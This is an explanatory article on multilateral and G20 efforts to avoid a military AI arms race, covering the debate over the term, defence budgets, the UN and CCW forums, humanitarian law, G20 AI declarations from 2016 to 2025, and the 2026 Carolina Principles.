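# G20 and other multilateral efforts to avoid an AI arms race

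## What an AI arms race is, and which forums have tried to prevent one

In an AI arms race, rival states build up military artificial intelligence faster, or with less caution, because each fears the other's progress. Since the mid-2010s, governments have tried to limit such competition through the United Nations, a 1980 weapons treaty whose members meet in Geneva, regional organisations and dedicated summits. The G20, a group of large economies, has also taken up AI, though mainly as an economic matter. Almost all the commitments from these forums are voluntary.

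From early on, people have used the phrase "AI arms race" to argue both for restraint and for competing. In 2015 a group of prominent AI and robotics researchers who wanted governments to hold back warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be almost unavoidable if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior US defence official, spoke of a possible AI arms race while asking for more money to compete in it.

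### Weapons, military uses and AI itself

An AI arms race can mean any of three competitions. The narrowest is over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The second is over military AI more broadly. Governments that answered a UN survey, summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics, predictive maintenance, training and the defence of computer networks. Until recently, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, according to a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The General Assembly widened the subject in late 2024.

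In its broadest sense, an AI arms race is a competition over general AI capability, most of which private companies develop for civilian customers, so an agreement about drones would do little to slow it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats such a contest as an arms race in its own right, and one in which humanity could lose control of the technology.

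### The dispute over the term

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, argues against the phrase "AI arms race". Scharre uses Michael D. Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term "arms race" to rivals of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

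The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but Scharre argued that they do not meet the one about spending. One estimate put US defence research spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed force that learns to use the technology. The small share shows that AI was not driving total spending upwards, but not how fast spending on AI itself was growing.

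Scharre also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. Roff (2019), in *The frame problem*, had already complained that talk of an arms race misrepresents what countries are doing, since AI is often one tool inside a larger system. This matters for writing rules because, as Jagtiani and Sabatino (2024) note in *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance*, officials can say what a submarine is, but nobody has settled what counts as military AI.

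On the other side, the historian Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, compares the US–Chinese contest to the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War. Better evidence comes from the behaviour of the two governments. The New York Times reporters Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian write in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme was behind after China showed drones able to fly alongside fighter jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The officials pressed manufacturers to speed up, and one manufacturer, Anduril, then began producing a similar-looking aircraft three months ahead of schedule. Georgetown University researchers found the same pattern of each side pushing the other to escalate in thousands of Chinese procurement documents, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's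 army wants to weaponize AI*.

Budgets have also changed since 2021, but they are no easier to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that had $225.9 million the year before. The whole request was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current budget. If approved, that increase would easily exceed Wallace's threshold. However, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported in October that Congress had still not approved the package that contains most of the money for autonomous systems.

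How much of this is spending on AI depends on what is counted. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion for drones and related systems. Most of it would pay for drones, defences against drones and supply lines under attack; only $4.5 billion falls under "collaborative autonomy". If that item alone is counted, AI makes up about 0.3 percent of the total request. The share rises to about 7 percent if the count includes the full $53.6 billion and the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure listed in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

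Outside estimates differ even on China's total military spending. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites two respected estimates of the 2024 defence budget, about $235 billion and about $318 billion. According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the Pentagon believes real spending may exceed the official figure by 32 to 63 percent. Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides, so nobody can yet say whether the two countries meet it for military AI.

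Under a looser definition, an arms race is one in which rivals hurry or cut corners because each fears the other. This definition does not depend on budget figures, and the evidence for such a race is stronger. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals do not quite match those of the people using them. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but also expects rivals to cut corners, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, as a precedent. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

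Arbel and Tokson nonetheless want to drop the metaphor. They argue that a race has a finish line and this competition has none, because rivals soon copy or steal whatever the leader discovers. They admit one possible exception, an AI able to improve itself, but set it aside because they think returns to such improvement would probably diminish. Much of their argument depends on that forecast. They also worry that calling the competition a race helps to create one, since each government reads the other's investment as hostile and invests more. Several contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection, share the worry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and companies in the United States and elsewhere use the phrase "arms race" to oppose regulation at home and limits abroad.

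Even if there is an arms race, it does not have to end in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises research finding that the link between arms races and war depends on how hostile the rivals already are, whether the new weapons favour attack over defence, and whether each side is reacting to the other or simply modernising at the same time.

### The dangers that governments cite

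Diplomats have mostly discussed the consequences of an AI arms race rather than how to define one. Thirty-one UN member states submitted views for the Secretary-General's 2025 report. The summary refers to "several States" without naming or counting them, so it is better evidence of what governments worry about than of how many share those worries.

The first concern the report lists is speed. AI shortens the time between noticing a threat and acting on it, so commanders have less time to question the information on their screens. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, an opponent that keeps people in charge of each decision risks losing and is tempted to automate too. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where automated systems have set off sudden crashes in share prices. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too quickly, because a regulator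 can impose the same pause on every competitor. Armed forces have no such regulator, so any common pause would require an agreement among states.

A related fear is that a faulty sensor or a misread manoeuvre might start an exchange of fire that neither government wanted, and that the fighting might escalate too quickly for people to stop it. Some governments think AI could also lower the threshold for using force. Jagtiani and Sabatino suggest, as one reason, that leaders who expect precise strikes and few casualties may be more willing to order an attack.

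The last concern is proliferation. States told the Secretary-General that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that incorporate AI. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported in November 2026. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists nearly all of these dangers in a single paragraph, along with the risk of "an emerging arms race".

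Governments also see advantages in military AI, which is partly why they disagree about rules. In their replies to the Secretary-General, some predicted that better information would calm crises and spare civilians, or that AI would help inspectors check compliance with arms control agreements. Russia argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator and make fewer errors.

### The forums

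No single body is responsible for military AI. The forums that have dealt with it, or might have been expected to, differ in their membership, what they may discuss and how binding their decisions are.

| Forum | Members | Subject | How it decides | Can it make binding law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | The world economy, including civilian AI | Consensus | No |
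| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 states parties | Particular weapons; autonomous weapons since the 2010s | Consensus | Yes, through protocols, for the states that accept them |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Any UN matter; autonomous weapons and military AI | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions | No, though it can start treaty negotiations |
| UN Security Council | 15 UN members, five of them permanent | Threats to international peace | Nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | Yes, for all UN members |
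| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Governments that choose to attend | Military AI of every kind | Each government decides whether to endorse the text | No |
| Regional bodies, such as the African Union and the EU | States of one region | Varies | Mostly consensus | Seldom; the EU can legislate for its members in some fields |

The CCW comes closest to combining a relevant subject with the power to make binding rules. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but it applies only to weapons. The General Assembly and the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, discuss military AI more widely but cannot bind anyone. The Security Council can, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial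 intelligence and international peace and security* that South Korea was not seeking a decision when it called the Council's September 2025 debate on AI. They also point out that the UN keeps its work on civilian AI strictly separate from its work on military AI. AI capability has civilian origins and some military uses, so there is no obvious UN forum for addressing the contest over capability itself.

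The consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a proposal, explains much of what follows. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. A month later the members of the CCW, who needed everyone's agreement, settled for two more years of expert work and left open whether the result would be binding. The rule also has defenders. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that the CCW's expert group had brought in the states doing the relevant research, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Those states might well stay away from a body that could outvote them.

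### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying it. Cuba, which has not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, told the same 2023 meeting that it retains the right to use them. Similarly, a military power that disliked a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons could decline to join it.

A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments. Resolution 80/57, for example, "encourages" states to hold further exchanges and "calls upon" CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument. It "decides" only to put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own work, and has used it to commission reports and convene meetings on military AI.

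A declaration from the G20 or a REAIM summit is a political commitment. Governments that break it may face embarrassment or lose their partners' trust, but they break no law. This makes such texts easier to accept. In 2023, for example, the disarmament committee approved a voluntary framework on ammunition management by 169 votes to none. Iran voted for it while stressing that every provision was "purely voluntary".

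### Why humanitarian law already applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the use of AI in war even though there is no treaty on military AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect. These rules apply whatever the attacker uses. The International Court of Justice took this view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that humanitarian law covers future weapons as well as past ones. States that have joined the 1977 protocol that codifies many of these rules must also review each new weapon before adopting it, to see whether the law would forbid its use.

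The CCW's experts agreed by 2019 that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The General Assembly has added that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

Russia concludes that existing law needs no adaptation. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law worldwide, wants new binding rules because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will strike may be unable to judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful. Humanitarian law is also limited as a way to prevent an arms race, because it restrains how armed forces fight. Except for weapons that no one could use lawfully, it does not restrict how many AI-enabled systems a state builds or how quickly it puts them into service.

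## The G20's AI commitments from 2016 to 2025

Humanitarian law does not limit how much military AI states can build, so any limit needs the consent of the governments building it. Many of those governments, including the United States, China, Russia and India, belong to the G20, which has discussed AI since 2016. Its AI texts deal with economic growth, regulation and access to the technology. The leaders' declarations of 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025 do not mention military AI.

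### How the G20 decides

The G20 has no charter and no permanent secretariat. Members take turns holding the presidency for a year. The presiding government chooses the priorities, runs the preparatory meetings and hosts the leaders' summit. It can also set up task forces, which later presidencies can keep or drop. In the Rio de Janeiro declaration (2024), leaders called the group "Leaders-led and informal" and said it should remain so. AI issues mostly reach the leaders through digital economy ministers. G20 defence ministers have no equivalent meeting.

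Declarations require consensus, and members sometimes reach it by recording their disagreement in the text. In the G20's Osaka declaration (2019), other members reaffirm the Paris climate agreement in one paragraph, and the United States defends its withdrawal in the next. Leaders who could not agree about the war in Ukraine recorded in the New Delhi declaration (2023) that there were "different views and assessments of the situation". More often, drafters adjust the strength of the verb. Leaders "commit" to some things and "endeavour" to do others, and they may merely "welcome" or "take note of" a document written by others.

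Even the most firmly worded G20 commitments bind members politically, not legally. In *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, Kirton and Warren (2024) counted 174 "politically binding" commitments at Rio, down from 242 at New Delhi.

### From Hangzhou to the 2019 AI Principles

The G20 began to discuss the digital economy in 2016, when China hosted the summit in Hangzhou. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) says that China presented AI as part of a "New Industrial Revolution" and called on all countries to cooperate to speed up its benefits and reduce its harms. Germany convened the first meeting of digital economy ministers in 2017. At the 2018 summit in Buenos Aires, leaders predicted that new technologies would transform work and promised to support people through the change, as Raina and Batra (2024) recount in the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final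 Compliance Report*.

Later G20 summits have kept returning to the G20 AI Principles, which were produced under Japan's presidency. In June 2019, trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba and annexed the principles to the G20 ministers' statement (2019). They took the wording from a recommendation adopted a month earlier by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia do not belong to the OECD, so the G20's main contribution was to widen support for an existing text. These governments supported a sentence asking those who build and run AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

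The annex has two sections. Section 1 sets out five principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- "AI actors", meaning those who build and run the systems, should respect human rights and build in safeguards "such as capacity for human determination".
- They should disclose enough for people to understand a system's decisions and challenge those that harm them.
- Systems should be robust and secure, and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse.
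- AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work.

The Principles' phrase about human determination is their closest equivalent to the demand for human control that dominates debates about autonomous weapons, but it is much weaker because the safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context".

Section 2 recommends that governments consider long-term public investment in AI research, improve access to data and computing, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate with one another. The G20 "supports" Section 1, which sets standards for developers and operators, but only "takes note" of Section 2. Governments thus gave weaker backing to the recommendations for themselves, including the one on international cooperation.

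The annex neither mentions armed forces nor excludes them, so a government could apply the Principles to its military. Its examples, however, come from workplaces, data sharing and retraining. The annex also doesn't suggest any limit on how capable AI should become or how fast it should advance. The section on government policy instead encourages more investment.

Three weeks after Tsukuba, the leaders met in Osaka. In their declaration they "commit to a human-centered approach to AI" but do not define it. They only "welcome" the Principles, which are more detailed and which they describe as non-binding. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, lists the human-centred approach as a commitment and puts the clause about the Principles in square brackets.

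Over the next three years, the G20's focus within AI changed with each presidency. Under Saudi Arabia in 2020, members gathered examples of national policies that put the Principles into practice and held a dialogue on trustworthy AI in the pandemic response. Italy's presidency in 2021 concentrated on helping small firms adopt AI. Turobov notes that Indonesia's interests in 2022 included tourism chatbots that could switch to giving advice in a disaster.

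### New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg

By the New Delhi summit in September 2023, generative AI had made regulation urgent for many governments. The leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". They also said they would pursue "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises the benefits of AI and takes account of its risks. They reaffirmed the 2019 Principles and agreed to "endeavour to share information" about how they were using AI in the digital economy.

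The New Delhi text also lists issues that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, safety, bias and "appropriate human oversight". The sentence doesn't specify who must address them or by when. A government could meet this standard with a law, a voluntary code or a conference.

Brazil's presidency in 2024 put more weight on unequal access. The digital ministers, meeting in Maceió, warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They called for joint research and for "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing on mutually agreed terms", according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. The words "on mutually agreed terms" let a country with advanced technology decline to share it.

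In Rio in November, the leaders repeated the New Delhi pledge on international governance almost word for word. They added that developing countries should have a voice and recognised a role for the United Nations "alongside other existing fora". They reaffirmed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and welcomed a plan by labour ministers to write guidelines for AI at work. Their wording on regulation became slightly more cautious. In New Delhi they had promised an approach that "takes into account the risks", while in Rio they said they would "seek to promote" one that "will limit risks".

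South Africa then set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and the G20's Johannesburg declaration (2025) included a separate section on AI. The most concrete part of that section concerns Africa. Leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, described as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged wider access to computing power, training and data on the continent. They also encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", to be developed with voluntary contributions of money and expertise.

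The Johannesburg text is weaker on governance than its predecessors. Leaders reaffirmed the 2019 Principles and recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations, but they replaced their earlier promise of further discussions "on international governance for AI" with a promise of "further discussions to unlock the full potential of AI". They also dropped the pledge of a pro-innovation approach to regulation and the endorsement of UNESCO's recommendation, though they kept the long list of issues to address.

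The United States played no part in drafting the final text. President Trump had said that American officials would stay away because of allegations that South Africa persecutes its white minority. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that envoys drew up the draft without the US the day before leaders adopted it, and that a White House official called the process "shameful". The reference to international governance therefore did not disappear because of American objections during drafting, although other members may have anticipated or shared such objections.

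South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke of "overwhelming consensus". Although any G20 member can object, those present treated their own agreement as sufficient. Their declaration also called for the G20 to continue "on the basis of consensus, with all members participating on an equal footing". The last leaders' text on AI that the United States joined therefore dates from Rio, under the previous administration. The United States nevertheless took over the presidency for 2026.

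### What the leaders said about war and weapons

In New Delhi, the leaders justified staying out of security questions by writing that the G20 "is not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues", although such issues can have serious effects on the world economy. The G20 has not applied this rule strictly. The same declaration contains a sentence on nuclear weapons, and most of the declarations deal with war or weapons outside their passages on AI.

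| Summit | Main commitment on AI | Statements on war and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 2019 | A human-centred approach | Support for curbs on the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Further discussions on international governance for AI | Use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible"; concern about trafficking in small arms; a call to stop attacks on food and energy infrastructure |
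| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | The same, with more attention to developing countries | Recommitment to "a world free of nuclear weapons"; condemnation of attacks on civilians |
| Johannesburg, 2025 | International cooperation and further discussions, with no mention of governance | Commitment to act in line with humanitarian law; condemnation of attacks on civilians; rejection of starvation as a method of warfare |

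None of the four declarations mentions autonomous weapons, AI in targeting or AI in the command of nuclear forces. Where "security" appears near AI, the term refers to the security of digital systems and data. A general promise to respect humanitarian law, such as the one made in Johannesburg, covers attacks that use AI but adds nothing to states' existing legal obligations.

G20 leaders can therefore speak about weapons, and no rule prevented them from adding a line on military AI. But the sentences on nuclear weapons clearly responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had raised fears of nuclear use and disrupted food and energy supplies, which are core G20 concerns. Military AI had caused no comparable economic shock, and other forums were already discussing it.

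### Turobov's study of 71 documents

Turobov finds reason for hope in the same texts. For a Cambridge University project, he and his colleagues analysed 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and report that "the language of competition, race and rivalry never appears in G20 AI governance contexts". All nine presidencies, held by democracies, monarchies and authoritarian states, described AI as a matter for cooperation, even during a pandemic and a war in Europe.

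Turobov infers that G20 members have deliberately kept AI governance separate from their other rivalries and built a cooperative norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. In Turobov's view, this challenges the idea that an AI arms race is inevitable. Turobov argues that repeated language limits what governments can later do and gives them something to return to when tensions ease, but accepts that technical collaboration may be limited and notes that the documents barely touch on who owns AI systems and profits from them.

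The published account gives no list of documents, no search terms and no rule for deciding what counts as an AI governance context, so nobody else can repeat the count. Readers also cannot tell which uses of "competition" were counted. The 2019 annex recommends that governments adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", which refers to competition between companies, whereas Turobov presumably meant rivalry between states. If so, the finding is consistent with the leaders' declarations, but it depends on a judgement about meaning that the article does not explain.

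A more serious weakness of the inference is that the G20's documents would look the same if its members had no cooperative norm and simply kept military matters out of their AI talks. The officials who write about AI come from digital and economic ministries and discuss small firms, schools, farming and jobs, so one would not expect them to mention an arms race, whatever their governments were building elsewhere. The consensus rule makes a mention even less likely, since neither the United States nor China would accept a sentence that accused it of racing.

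Turobov's reading has some merit. G20 texts sometimes mention rivalry even though they require consensus. In Osaka, the leaders wrote that "trade and geopolitical tensions have intensified", and in Johannesburg they referred to "rising geopolitical and geo-economic competition". They could have written something similar about AI, so leaving rivalry out of the AI passages was probably a choice.

The leaders may have made that choice to avoid a quarrel. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This trade dispute between two members concerns the most important input to AI and falls well within the G20's economic remit, yet the AI passages from New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg do not mention it. Because the leaders left this dispute out of those passages too, their silence on military competition is weak evidence that they have agreed to restrain it.

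Better evidence of a norm would be a government delaying a military programme and citing its G20 commitments, or other members invoking those commitments to criticise a rival's build-up. Turobov offers no example of either. Meanwhile, the Pentagon pressed manufacturers to speed up after seeing Chinese drones on parade in September 2025, two months before the Johannesburg summit. The 71 documents show that rivals can keep agreeing on language about civilian AI while competing over its military uses. These agreements keep officials in contact, which may be useful, but they do not slow the competition.

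Konstantinos Komaitis makes a similar argument about Johannesburg in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Komaitis sees major economies agreeing to treat AI as a means of development rather than primarily as an instrument of geopolitical competition. Because governance norms are "sticky" once set, Komaitis warns, the United States may have to accept rules others have written. Komaitis acknowledges that G20 declarations are non-binding and often aspirational.

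The Johannesburg declaration supports this reading less than Komaitis suggests. Komaitis writes that members insisted in it that AI be "human-centered" and "development-oriented", but neither term appears in its paragraphs on AI. Both appear in heise online's account of the ministers' text from Maceió a year earlier. The declaration also does not repeat the pledge to discuss international governance, which members had made at two consecutive summits.

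### How the G20 Research Group scores compliance

Every year, the G20 Research Group tries to determine whether G20 members keep their promises. Its analysts pick a few commitments from each summit and look for relevant actions by each member. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. For the New Delhi summit, they picked nine commitments, including the promise to promote cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI.

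Raina and Batra's final report covers 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. All 20 members assessed (19 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, and the European Union) scored +1 on the AI commitment, for an average of 100 percent.

The scoring rules explain much of this result. A member earned +1 if it had promoted both international cooperation on AI and discussion of international governance. The analysts treated work on governance as a kind of cooperation, so a single action could meet both requirements. The action did not have to be new, and a spoken affirmation could count towards cooperation. A government would have scored −1 only if it had done nothing to promote international cooperation on AI for 13 months.

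The actions counted in Argentina's entry include a seminar on web accessibility and AI, organised with a regional telecommunications body, and a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty". The entry also cites a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Every G20 country has a seat in the Assembly, so each could cite the same resolution.

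The analysts applied their rules to the promise as the leaders had written it, and the assessment is loose mainly because the promise was. Governments can keep a commitment to hold further discussions just by talking. The score shows that no member withdrew from international talks on AI in the year after the New Delhi summit, which was not certain given the war in Europe. It cannot show that the G20 caused any of this activity. Governments had their own reasons to discuss AI at the UN, the OECD and the AI safety summits, and most would probably have done so without the New Delhi declaration.

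Because every member got full marks, the scores also cannot distinguish governments that worked hard for common rules from those that only attended. The leaders had not promised restraint, so the scores don't measure it, and a member could have doubled its spending on autonomous weapons during those 13 months and still scored +1.

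## The Carolina Principles and the 2026 US presidency of the G20

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, then took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and cut back the agenda. Its three priorities for 2026 were less regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and new technologies. It dropped climate change, debt, development and inequality, according to *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos and Lindsay, 2025). AI remained on the agenda because it fitted the third priority.

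American officials also tried to narrow the leaders' declaration. The leaders' negotiators, known as sherpas, met in Washington at the end of June 2026 to work on the draft. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegates, who said the Americans had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. The United States wanted the declaration to cover immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Crime and terrorism are security matters, so Washington was not confining the G20 to economics, but the delegates did not list military AI among its proposals.

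President Trump also excluded South Africa, a full member, and invited Poland as a guest. The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* lists every other member as present when preparations began. The South African broadcaster EWN reported that Zane Dangor, a South African official, called the exclusion a breach of G20 rules. The G20 has no charter under which anyone could rule on the complaint. Sidiropoulos warns that later presidencies may follow the precedent. If they do, a host could secure consensus by leaving out a member likely to object.

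### What the ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, hosted a meeting of commerce and technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Executives had an unusually large role in the programme. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke in person, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video.

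The ministers issued a general statement, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, and a short text on AI training. Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The full G20 has 21 members, so the figure is consistent with a group without South Africa. The ministers listed no signatories and wrote only on behalf of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

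The G20 ministers' statement (2026) has six parts, on innovation policy, public services, technical skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. Some of it reflects American preferences. For example, the ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. They also list forced technology transfer and unnecessary requirements to store data locally among the trade barriers they will "seek to identify and address".

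The hosts got less of what they wanted on copyright. Lutnick had argued at the meeting that AI companies should be able to train on copyrighted works under fair use. The ministers only noted that some countries rely on prior consent and others on exceptions to copyright, and left the question to each member's own legal process.

The statement contains one reference to the G20's 2019 AI Principles, which ministers only "acknowledge", whereas leaders had previously reaffirmed them.

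The training text, the *G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), sets out nine aims, such as apprenticeships, AI education in schools and retraining for current workers. Companies and universities can support these aims through a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact.

### The Carolina Principles

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) never mentions artificial intelligence. Kratsios argued that governments should stop treating each new technology as a unique policy problem, so the ministers wrote principles meant for any new technology. The document contains 24 aims, each introduced by the words "We aim to", and groups them by the stages a technology passes through: research, testing and commercialisation, and widespread adoption.

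Most of the aims for the first two stages are familiar industrial policy. Governments should fund basic research, simplify grant applications, help laboratories sell their discoveries and act as early customers for new products. They should also offer regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision while exempt from some rules.

The third group, on regulation, attracted most of the attention. Its first aim is to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate". For example, a medical regulator would oversee AI used in diagnosis and a financial regulator would oversee AI used in lending, each using its knowledge of the field. New regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address".

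The published Principles contain no clause against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although several accounts go further than this wording. Bloomberg's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* (Eastland) reports that the document calls on governments to avoid creating such bodies. The United States did want this. The White House had asked Congress not to create a federal body to write AI rules, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. On the day the meeting opened, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other members not to set up oversight bodies either. The Principles' preference for existing frameworks counts against a new regulator, but a government could create one to fill a gap without contradicting anything it had endorsed.

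Kratsios also described a stricter agreement than the one the ministers wrote. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, by Rozen and Whittington of Reuters, reports that he told delegates the signatory countries had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. In prepared remarks quoted by GDN Online, he said governments would "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, whereas the ministers used the looser word "focus". Other delegations may have negotiated the change, or Kratsios may have been paraphrasing.

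Under the Principles, governments should consult companies when setting research priorities and should bring voluntary, industry-led standards into testing early. But the ministers did not hand safety decisions over to companies. Huang had come closer to proposing that, telling reporters that companies were responsible for safe development and that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

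The ministers also asked regulators to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors", meaning the benefits that people miss while a useful product waits for approval. This is reasonable, but the ministers emphasized speed, since they included no matching aim about the cost of adopting a technology too early. They referred to risk in more general terms, asking for "appropriate risk management" in trials and for standards that balance risks against opportunities where appropriate.

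### Military use and rivalry between states

None of the three Chapel Hill texts mentions armed forces, weapons or war. Ministers list health care, education, transport and emergency management among the public services they want AI to improve, but they do not list defence. In the passage on supply chains, they refer to "security" and "sectors of strategic importance" without explaining either term.

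The principles did not exclude military technology, though. A government could use their advice on speeding up procurement and the move from laboratory to market to help a drone manufacturer as easily as a medical start-up. The ministers neither recommended nor limited such uses, leaving the choice to each government.

The statement does mention national advantage. Ministers hope that their policies will "strengthen national competitiveness", although Turobov found that earlier G20 texts on AI never used the language of competition. They meant economic performance, and every country can become more productive at once. Trump, by contrast, said of the contest with China that month that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MyJoyOnline's *US rejects pleas from OpenAI, Anthropic for global AI standards*.

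### Why China and Russia could endorse the text

The simplest explanation for the endorsement is that it required almost nothing of the members. The Principles are non-binding, and ministers agreed to apply them flexibly, according to each country's laws and circumstances. They set no deadlines or reporting requirements, and no one is responsible for checking compliance. China can keep its controls on AI services, and the European Union can keep its AI Act by arguing that the Act covers risks that older laws did not.

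The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Governments that dislike outside scrutiny have good reason to welcome this. Kratsios recommended the Principles as suitable for "any legal system", and the only political value they require is a general respect for "fundamental freedoms".

The ministers also did not mention the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Lutnick indicated at the meeting he saw no reason to relax. Signing therefore did not require China to accept the restrictions or the United States to defend them.

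TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes China's agreement as tactical because China and the United States both have strong AI industries and benefit if other countries keep their rules light. This is plausible, since Chinese companies are winning customers abroad with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, the article quotes no Chinese official to support this interpretation.

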